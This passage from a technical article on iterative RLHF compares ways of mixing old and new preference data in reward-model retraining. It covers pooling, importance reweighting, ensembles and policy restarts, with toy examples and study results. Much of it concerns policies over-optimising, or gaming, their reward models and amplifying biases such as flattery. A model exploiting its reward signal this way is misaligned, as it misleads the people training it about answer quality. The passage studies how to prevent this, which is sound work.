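| 10 | 100,000 | 10% | 9 | 36,000 |

The last column gives the size of an equally weighted dataset with about the same statistical precision, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In round 10, restoring the newest batch to half the total weight reduces the pool's effective size by almost two-thirds, because the reward model then depends heavily on 10,000 labels and their noise.

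A large reward model that trains for long enough can fit the old and new comparisons together, even if the new ones are a small share of the data. The share matters more when the model is too small to fit both, or when the new batch corrects an error that the old data barely penalises.

Larger batches in later rounds also slow the dilution of new data. Meta's batches for Llama 2 grew so much that the last of the 14 contained 17.6% of all the comparisons, compared with 7.1% if all the batches had been the same size.

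### The last 3,000 labels in the Atari experiments

Christiano and colleagues also worried about dilution in their 2017 system. Its reward model normally trained on all the comparisons collected so far, but for Atari games they kept only the last 3,000 labels and looped over them continuously. They wanted new labels, which might describe a different kind of play, to have enough weight once the total became large. The runs with human feedback used 5,500 labels, so the buffer would have discarded the first 2,500 by the end, including all 500 that described an untrained player.

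This buffer of the last 3,000 labels would have covered more than four-fifths of the run, because the system requested labels about ten times as fast at the start of training as at the end. By comparison, the 500-sample buffer that failed to prevent alignment collapse in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues covered only 2.5% of its run. A buffer's length in labels is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the policy changes between labels.

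Christiano and colleagues did not compare the buffer with keeping every label. The simulated robot tasks used at most 1,400 labels, so the buffer never reached its limit of 3,000 in those tasks.

### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues compared mixing methods most directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and their gold reward model had 7 billion. They took the prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulating human feedback.

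Each of the four rounds added one comparison for each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model from the same starting checkpoint every time, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps, usually with eight random seeds. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the policy's reward by 0.02 points, which made over-optimisation easy to provoke.

The experiments compared latest-only training, pooling and a fixed-size sample, restarting the policy from the reference policy each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the gold score positive even at high divergences. Pooling did best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in round 2. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than latest-only training. Including each prompt exactly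 once in the sample helped only a little.

Pooling's advantage may come from its larger dataset rather than from mixing old and new data. By round 4 it used 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods used 1,000 each. Wolf and colleagues connect the result to earlier evidence that larger datasets reduce over-optimisation. The fixed-size sample tests mixing more cleanly because it had the same amount of data as latest-only training, and its benefit was small.

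Coverage may also have contributed. A policy that restarts each round first produces outputs like those from round 1, then moves toward outputs like the latest ones. Pooled data covers this whole range, while the latest data covers mainly the end of it.

The reason may not matter much to a developer with a fixed labelling budget, who has already paid for the extra 3,000 comparisons, but it matters more for predicting results at a larger scale. A reward model trained on only 1,000 comparisons has too little data, so quadrupling that number should help a great deal. Adding old data to a batch of 200,000 might help less.

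Gains had mostly levelled off by the fourth round, and some over-optimisation remained under every method. The newest batch was still a quarter of the pooled data in that round, so the experiment was too short to show what happens when pooling reduces it to a tenth.

### Combining reward models instead of data

A developer who has kept the old reward models can combine them instead of pooling the comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights to make a single new model.

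Suppose the policy has learned a trick that the three oldest reward models score at 5 and the newest, whose training data includes the trick, scores at 1. Averaging the scores still gives the trick a reward of 4, while taking the lowest score reduces it to 1. The disadvantage of taking the lowest score is that a single outdated model can also lower the reward for a good answer that it never learned to judge.

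With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. Averaging the weights performed about the same, except at moderate KL divergences. At 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked substantially better, and by the fourth round both performed nearly as well as pooling.

Combining scores avoids retraining on old data, but policy training takes more compute because in round 10 every output would need scores from ten models. Averaging the models' weights avoids this extra compute.

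### Comparing whole distributions of scores

An average score can hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions of scores on 2,000 held-out prompts every 300 steps.

They first rescaled each model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that scores of 1, 2 and 3 count as equivalent to 10, 20 and 30. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

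MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are different scores from the reward model, and b and b′ are different scores from the gold reward model. The function k is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two distant ones. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

With pooling, the discrepancy fell at first, as the policy's outputs became more like those in the reward model's training data. It then rose at high KL divergences in every round, fastest in the first. The average scores did not show this.

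However, MMD ignores which output received which score. If the gold reward model scores three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −1, the distributions match perfectly even though the ranking is backwards. Latest-only training had a consistently low MMD in the final round but produced lower gold scores than pooling. A low MMD is therefore a poor reason to choose one mixing method over another.

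### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Old errors can survive in the policy as well as in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for the policy in each round: the reference policy, the final policy of the previous round, and a blend of weights given by

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

Setting η to 1 continues from the last policy, and smaller values undo part of the previous round's training.

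Restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from their last weights over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. With the same fixed-size sampling of comparisons, policies that restarted each round improved every time. The researchers attribute the difference to a loss of variety in the continued policies' outputs, which leaves few better answers for an improved reward model to reinforce.

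Blending improved steadily each round but still performed worse than restarting, and it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most severely. It did considerably better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues expect that it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, because restarting from the reference policy each time limits the policy to what it can gain in one round of training.

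### Anthropic's test at equal data size

Anthropic's 2022 experiment held the amount of data constant, unlike the comparison between pooling and latest-only training. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources to the one trained on about 44,000 early comparisons.

In the mixture, newer comparisons replaced about two-thirds of the early ones, and the policy still improved. The newer sources included far more outputs at the top of the reward model's score range, where the researchers had found the model least reliable.

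However, both policies trained with some early data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining 15,000 early comparisons were useful. The four-round simulation suggests they might have helped only modestly. In that simulation, moving from round 1 to round 4 helped a great deal even with latest-only training, while replacing part of the newest batch with older comparisons helped only slightly. Both experiments covered only a few rounds, and neither tested whether the reward model had lost a specific rule it had learned earlier.

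### Data from outside the loop

Old comparisons can come from models other than the developer's own policies. Meta began training its Llama 2 reward models on public datasets comparing other models' outputs, because it had not yet collected enough comparisons of its own. It kept the public data even after it had collected enough. The researchers had seen no harm from this data, and thought it might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit.

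Meta chose the mix of training data for its helpfulness and safety reward models after extensive experiments. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts sampled from its safety comparisons and from the public datasets. It trained the safety model on 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The 10% was especially useful when both answers were safe, presumably because people then preferred the more helpful one.

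Meta published no comparison with a reward model trained without the public data, so the claim that it discouraged exploitation remains a hypothesis.

In more recent work on the AI characters in Meta's apps, Nie and colleagues trained their reward models on pooled comparisons. With each model update, however, they rebuilt the set of high-scoring answers used to fine-tune the policy, drawing on the most recent user conversations. The Llama 2 developers, by contrast, had added old answers back after their policy lost its skill at rhyming.

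Nie and colleagues also removed near-duplicate prompts from the conversations they selected, limited each character to 3% of the conversations, and required at least 10% to be opening exchanges. These limits stop a popular character from dominating the data. They would not by themselves preserve a rule that can be learned only from old comparisons, because even a varied set of recent conversations may contain no example of it.

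### Reweighting old comparisons towards the current policy

If a developer cannot afford new labels, the old comparisons still include some outputs that the current policy might plausibly write. Importance weighting makes those count more. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama applied it to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For an old comparison between outputs A and B, the weight is

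w = (p_now(A) × p_now(B)) / (p_old(A) × p_old(B))

where p_now is an output's probability under the current policy and p_old is its probability under the policy that originally wrote it. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison's loss counts 1.5 times. Averaged over enough old comparisons, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons of the current policy's outputs.

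Weighting the data helps only if the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. In that case, the weighting moves the model's unavoidable errors away from the outputs that the policy now produces.

Ackermann and colleagues first showed this in a simulation where the policy outputs two numbers and the reward model has only four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, but when they retrained the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best possible output in three rounds.

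They then trained language models, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as both labeller and judge. They collected comparisons only once, retrained the reward model twice with new weights, and continued training the policy after each update. The figures are win rates against reference answers:

| Task | Policy | Frozen reward model | Reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
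| Summaries | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run. Reweighting needed no new labels and took 19% longer than standard training (653 minutes instead of 549). In a test that used a commercial language model as labeller and judge instead of the gold reward model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

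### How much of the gain came from the weights

Importance weights become extreme for long texts. If the current policy is 5% more likely to write each token in two 100-token outputs, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a handful of comparisons can dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights to

(p_now / (0.9 × p_old + 0.1 × p_now))^0.001

where p_now and p_old are now the probabilities of the whole pair. The fraction can never exceed 10, so the weight can never exceed 10^0.001, or 1.002. At the other extreme, a pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely keeps a weight of about 0.9. The flattened weights are so close to equal that the reward model must have trained on almost the same objective as before.

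Much of the improvement came from also moving the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each update. The researchers did this because they reasoned that the retrained reward model was now accurate on that policy's outputs. In one summarization experiment with a single run per method, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, and the full method gave 68.6% with one reweighted reward model and 71.7% with two.

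Retraining alone could account for some of the remaining gain, because a newly trained reward model makes slightly different errors from the one the policy has been exploiting. The published ablations do not include retraining with all weights set to 1, which would settle this. Powers up to 0.03 made the weights stronger but did not consistently improve results. The two-number simulation, which used the full weights, is still the better evidence for reweighting itself.

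These policies improved even though they continued from their last weights, which had trapped the policies in the four-round simulation. A larger KL coefficient may partly explain the difference. It was usually 0.05 or 0.1, at least 500 times the value that Wolf and colleagues used, although the reward scales also differed. Continuing from the last weights seems much safer if the policy has not already over-optimised.

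Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave better final results than retraining more often, after every 25,000 or 50,000. Ackermann and colleagues reset the value model at each update, and they suspect that its inaccurate estimates just after each reset misdirected the policy.

Importance weighting requires the old policy's probability for every output, so a developer cannot use it on comparisons whose source is unknown, including those in many public datasets.

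### Labels that the policy supplies

A developer can also collect new outputs and label them without people. One such method, Reward Learning on Policy, has the policy answer each prompt several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then labels an answer from the largest group as better than an answer from another group. Ackermann and colleagues tested their own version, with ten answers per prompt, on four of the combinations in their table. It did worse than a frozen reward model on three, for example 57.1% against 62.9% on summaries with the smallest policy. The most common answer is often not the best one, particularly for a summary.

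The method of Shi and colleagues assumes that the newer policy's answer is better than the older policy's. Two rounds of policy training, with one reward model update between them, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a correction for length. Three rounds of DPO with preferences from a frozen reward model reached 47.2%. On Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts, the method reached 38.4% and DPO reached 34.7%.

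Over-optimisation makes this assumption false. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, its newer answers are worse, and the method trains the next reward model to prefer them. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the newer answer scores much lower than the older one, but those scores come from the old reward model, so an answer that exploits it will score highly and pass the filter. They updated the reward model only once, so the experiment could not show whether such errors build up.

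### Choosing which new outputs to label

New labels from an independent source avoid this circularity, and choosing carefully which outputs to label can limit how many labels a developer needs. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the average score of three reward models and saved its outputs. They kept the half on which the models disagreed most. From those, they kept the half whose effect on the policy's training best matched the changes that would improve the policy on a validation set. GPT-4 then graded the remaining quarter from 1 to 5.

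The reward models trained to predict these grades, which the researchers first converted to each model's own range of scores. A grade of 5, for instance, corresponded to the top of that range. They then trained the policy again and measured its average score from a larger reward model:

| Reward model | New outputs labelled | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | None | 0.62 | 0.59 |
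| Gemma, 2 billion | Random quarter | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | Selected quarter | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | None | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | Random quarter | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | Selected quarter | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The runs without new labels used standard PPO. Selected outputs helped much more than the same number of random ones, so the choice of data mattered as well as how new it was.

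The update used only the newly graded outputs and no old comparisons. The smaller reward model still reached 69.3% accuracy on the helpfulness test set, compared with 66.4% after training on random outputs, which gives no sign of severe forgetting. On RewardBench, the method beat the alternatives in every category except reasoning, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected outputs included too few reasoning problems. A small, carefully chosen batch can therefore leave gaps that old data might have filled.

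### Adapting with unlabelled outputs

A reward model can also be adapted to new outputs without labelling any of them. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model on labelled comparisons from one setting and unlabelled text from another. The model learns to rank the labelled pairs, while training also reduces the earth mover's distance between its internal representations of the two kinds of text, as estimated by an additional component. The hope is that what the model learns from the labelled pairs will carry over to the second setting.

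Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It rose from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labelled text was clean and the test text was full of slang and spelling errors.

Wu and Choudhury did not test the method on the outputs of a changing policy, which are a harder case. Translation changes a text's words but should not change its quality. When a policy changes, the difference between old and new outputs may be what the reward model needs to judge. If the new answers are more flattering than the old ones, training the model to represent both the same way could remove the evidence of flattery, and no label would reveal the mistake.

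## What mixing can and cannot repair

A developer who adds old comparisons to the training set is relying on four premises:

- The old labels are still valid.
- The reward model can fit the old and new cases together.
- The new cases keep enough weight to change the scores.
- The errors are overshoots, so errors from different rounds point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

If all four hold, mixing should limit forgetting and damp oscillation. Any of them can fail while the others hold.

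### When the guidelines or annotators change

Old labels stay valid when the policy changes, but a change in the guidelines can make them wrong. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer an answer with emojis to the same answer without them, and the share falls to 30% after the developer asks for a plainer style. With 20,000 old comparisons of this type and 10,000 new ones, the pooled share is 57%, so a reward model trained on both sets adds 0.27 points for emojis. A model trained only on the new comparisons would subtract 0.85 points. New annotators with different tastes can cause the same conflict, but then the developer may want the average.

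This objection applies only to the judgements that changed. A label that ranks a correct answer above a wrong one is still valid after the emoji rule changes. To find the affected labels, the developer can have current labellers judge a few hundred old pairs again, then compare how often they match the old labels and how often they match each other. If these rates are 71% and 72%, standards have probably not changed much. If the match with the old labels falls to 50% on pairs that differ in emojis, the developer should relabel or discard those pairs. Alternatively, the developer can include the version of the guidelines in the reward model's input, so that the model can learn a separate emoji preference for each version and apply everything else it learns to both.

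Nie and colleagues report no conflicts between the batches they pooled for Meta's AI characters. They had kept their guidelines nearly constant, so this result does not show how well pooling works when guidelines change.

### Whether one reward model can fit everything

In the length example with a penalty strength b of 0.8, the first two batches have slopes of +100 and −25, so a reward model that can learn only one slope fits their average, +37.5. If it could learn the whole curve, the policy would move directly to 156 words, the best achievable length under the penalty.

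An appendix to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* describes an extreme case of limited capacity. The policy outputs 50 numbers, and only three of them affect true quality. Quality peaks at one point, but the reward model can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so it cannot represent a peak. In standard training, the policy increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. The reward model was trained only on the newest output, but training it on the complete history could not have fixed this, because it would still have been unable to represent the peak.

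The reward models for Meta's characters showed no forgetting, which suggests that they had enough capacity for both old and new cases. Capacity is harder to judge when old and new outputs differ subtly, because a model may fit both batches on average and still misjudge an unusual case.

### The length example with mixed data

Mixing can stop the oscillation even if the reward model can learn only a slope. The table continues the length example with b = 0.8 and equal batches:

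| Round | Latest only | Last two rounds | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| 2 | 69 | 147 | 147 |
| 3 | 264 | 118 | 153 |
| 4 | 20 | 185 | 155 |
| 5 | 325 | 161 | 155 |

In round 2, both mixing methods combine the 100-word and 225-word batches, and the policy moves to 147 words. In round 3, the two-round method drops the 100-word batch but keeps the 225-word overshoot. Its data average 186 words, so the slope is only +14 and the policy falls back to 118 words. Pooling keeps all three batches, and the policy moves to 153 words. The two-round method also settles at 156 words, but its swings shrink by only about a fifth per round, so removing 90% of the error takes about ten rounds.

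Mixing also widens the range of penalties under which training settles. In this example, averaging the last n rounds raises the limit on 1/b from 1 to n. Pooling has no limit, because each new batch has less influence than the one before. These limits are exact because each new length is a straight-line function of earlier ones. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves more generally that latest-only retraining of this form with finitely many parameters converges from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius, the factor that governs how errors grow in the long run, is below 1.

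Even with no limit, early swings can be large. With b = 0.2, a policy that starts 1 word too long under pooling misses its destination by −5, +10, −10, +5 and −1 words in the next five rounds, then reaches it in round 6. A developer who stopped after round 3 would have a policy 10 words too short, further off than at the start.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a more general result about learning from the whole history. It applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this property for suitable convex losses. If the developer picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would fit the data generated by the mixture better than the mixture itself does.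 This is true however strongly the data respond to the deployed models.

One of their examples is the threshold case from Perdomo and colleagues, in which the data are 0 if the model's prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. When the model is retrained on only the latest data, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Pooling the data from all rounds gives predictions of 1, 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, with swings that keep shrinking around the best value, ½.

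Like the repeated-retraining theorem, this theorem does not cover neural reward models. A stable mixture may still be a poor one, and it may take many deployments to reach. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers note that a large platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their faster method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which would be impractical for a language model.

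### Dilution and growing cost

The newest batch's shrinking share of the pool matters most when the old data contradict the new. Suppose that 90,000 old comparisons contain no flattery, and that 2,000 of 10,000 new ones pair a flattering answer with a plain one. If the flattering answer loses 70% of the time, the best-fitting penalty for flattery is 0.85 points, with or without the old comparisons. One pass through the pooled data also includes the same 2,000 examples as one pass through the new batch alone. The old comparisons provide no evidence against the penalty, but training on them can still interfere by pulling shared weights in other directions.

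If the old data do contradict the new, as in the emoji example, the developer can give new comparisons more weight or drop the earliest rounds. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses a similar remedy when averaging a series of retrained predictors. It leaves out those from a short stabilisation period at the start, because including them would preserve too much of the first predictor's influence.

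Pooling also processes more comparisons each round. Over n equal rounds, the total is (n + 1)/2 times that of latest-only training, or 25.5 times over fifty rounds. Training on a fixed-size sample of the pool avoids this growth. In the length example, the sample would produce the same lengths as pooling, because the labels are accurate and the average slope is the same. With noisy labels, sampling would discard useful information.

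### Errors that return with the same sign

The length example depends on errors that reverse. Suppose instead that the reward model overrates a confident tone by 1 point. The policy becomes more confident, labellers get used to the tone and reward it more, and the next reward model overrates it by 1.25 points. If every error returns 1.25 times as large, mixing gives these results:

| Round | Error with latest-only training | Error with pooling |
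|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 87 | 2.4 |

Pooling slows error growth because older batches contain smaller errors, but the errors in every batch are in the same direction, so they don't cancel. By round 20 the pooled error is growing by only about 1% per round. A developer could mistake this for stability, although the error has more than doubled and will keep growing.

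Pooling also slows recovery from errors that would shrink on their own. If each round of retraining reproduces the error in its data at 0.8 times its size, training on only the latest batch reduces the error to 0.41 of its original size after four rounds and 0.01 after twenty. With pooling, the figures are 0.64 and 0.47, because the old batches keep reintroducing the error.

If comparisons from outside the loop do not contain the error and always get a share f of the training weight, latest-only training multiplies the error by 1.25 × (1 − f) each round. The error therefore shrinks when f exceeds 20%, and it falls by a quarter per round when f is 40%. Old comparisons can do this if their labellers did not share the bias, but they need a fixed share of the weight, which ordinary pooling does not give them.

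Pooling can also weaken a bias that was in the first batch. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) pooled the original comparisons with new ones from 2,560 prompts per round, ranked by GPT-4.1. The policy amplified the bias less in later rounds, although its win rate also improved less. By then nearly all its answers showed the bias, so most new comparisons had it on both sides and contained no evidence about it. The improvement therefore came largely from diluting the misleading comparisons, in which only the preferred answer was biased, rather than from labels that corrected them.

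### The theorem on averaging two datasets

Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied mixing for predictive models in general. They make four main assumptions:

- **Limited response.** The χ² divergence between the data that two models produce, a measure of relative differences in probability, is at most ε times the average squared difference between their predictions.
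- **Comparable data.** Average squared differences between predictions stay within constant factors of their values on the original data, whichever model produced the data.
- **Curved loss.** The loss is strongly convex in the predictions, with curvature of at least γ. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this would require treating the score gap as the prediction and keeping it within bounds.
- **Limited gradient.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions never exceeds M.

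The set of possible prediction functions must also be convex and compact. Under these conditions, latest-only retraining converges if

ρ = √ε × M / γ < 1

Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem where retraining on only the latest dataset converges no faster than this theory guarantees and fails to reach the stable point when ρ is above 1. When they instead average the last two datasets, under a slightly stronger limit on the response, each change in the model is at most 0.866ρ times the larger of the previous two changes. This raises the threshold for ρ from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155.

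One step of the proof needs an extra condition because it assumes that the squared change over two rounds is at most twice the largest squared change in a single round. This is true if the second change reverses the first or is at right angles to it. If both changes point the same way, the squared change over two rounds can be four times that largest single-round value, and the calculated factor returns to ρ, with no gain over latest-only training. The reversed-feedback example fits this pattern, since averaging two rounds does not raise its limit above 1.

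The gain in the length example is larger, from 1 to 2, because all its errors lie along one line and reverse direction, so an overshoot can cancel the previous error. The theorem must hold for every problem that meets its assumptions, and its proof uses the sizes of the changes but not their directions, so it cannot account for this cancellation. The two thresholds also use different measures of how strongly the data respond. The proof gives lower thresholds for longer windows (1.08 for three datasets, 1.03 for four and 1 for five), whereas in the length example a longer window always raises the threshold.

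Khorsandi and colleagues also prove limits on how much any weighted combination of past datasets can help. For some problems under their assumptions, the error cannot shrink faster than by a factor of about 0.42ρ per round. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, the best factor any mixture can guarantee is half the one guaranteed by training on only the latest dataset. For example, if training on only the latest dataset guarantees a factor of 0.8 per round, no mixture can guarantee better than 0.4.

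One study tested mixing on data from a credit-scoring competition, in a simulation where rejected applicants could change some of their features. The researchers measured how much a model's loss changed when applicants responded to it, averaged over 500 runs. This measures how stable the data were and doesn't assess the quality of the predictions. Using two datasets instead of one cut the change in loss almost in half, especially in early rounds, and some benefit remained after 50 rounds. Each further increase in the window, the number of datasets used, helped less, and using half the history worked almost as well as using all of it. Time and memory rose in proportion to the window.

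They also show that any method that combines a fixed number of past datasets has the same stable points as latest-only retraining, because once the model stops changing, all those datasets are alike. Mixing can therefore help training reach a stable point, but it cannot improve a bad one. Giving one old batch a permanent share of the weight, however, can move the stable point. If the 100-word batch always had half the weight in the length example, the policy would settle at 177 words instead of 156, because that batch's comparisons would keep favouring much longer answers.

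### What old pairs add when labels are noisy

Random errors in separate batches partly cancel when the batches are pooled, but a bias that labellers share does not. In the length example with b = 2, an error of 20 in one batch's slope shifts the next policy by 10 words if training uses only that latest batch, and by 1 word if the batch is one of ten in the pool.

Pooling also keeps older pairs with clearer winners, but these cannot directly show which of two closely matched new answers is better when the difference depends on a feature the older pairs lack. Suppose answers have only recently begun to include worked examples, and 2,000 new comparisons pair an answer that has one with an answer that doesn't. The typical error in the estimated value of an example is about 0.045 points. Adding 90,000 old comparisons without any examples does not change that error.

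Old data can still help indirectly. Answers with examples are usually longer, so the reward model has to separate how much labellers value examples from how much they value length. If the correlation between the two features is 0.9 and the model must learn both effects from the new pairs, the typical error in the estimated value of an example rises to about 0.10, which is as large as the effect if the true value is 0.1 points. If the old comparisons have already established the value of length, the error returns to about 0.045. This works only if length has the same value in the new answers as in the old ones, which may not be true if the new answers are much longer.

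### Why one simulation improved and another collapsed

Wolf and colleagues found that over-optimisation decreased over repeated rounds, while Gauthier and colleagues found that standard retraining could collapse. The experiments had very different designs:

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, ten-number simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters | About 1,400 parameters | Only the final layer could change |
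| Start of each retraining | Original checkpoint | Last weights | Last weights |
| Training data | 1,000 new comparisons, or up to 4,000 pooled | Latest 50 ratings, 5 of them new | Newest four comparisons |
| Source of labels | Gold model with 7 billion parameters | Exact true quality | Frozen model with 1 billion parameters |
| Start of the policy | Usually the reference policy | Last policy | Last policy |
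| Length of the run | 4 rounds | 4,000 rounds | 500 steps |

The clearest evidence of collapse comes from the ten-number simulation, which had the most accurate labels of the three experiments, so bad labels cannot explain the difference. None of them used labels from humans, who have biases and change their standards.

Capacity explains part of the collapse. The wider network that largely avoided it had about 69,000 parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the small one. Larger reward models also did better in the four-round study.

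The data matter too, since keeping the full history helped in both simulations. Training on only the latest batch also brought improvement in the four-round study, but that batch was varied, with answers to 1,000 different prompts. The 50 recent ratings in the ten-number simulation had much less variety because they came from ten consecutive rounds of a policy whose outputs became nearly identical.

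The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Retraining seems most likely to collapse when a weak reward model learns from a small, uniform set of recent outputs, and either more capacity or a longer history of outputs can prevent it. The policy's starting point may also matter, because policies that continued from their last weights in the four-round study did not recover from over-optimisation. Gauthier and colleagues always continued from the last policy, so repeating their simulation but restarting the policy each round would show how much of the collapse depends on that choice.
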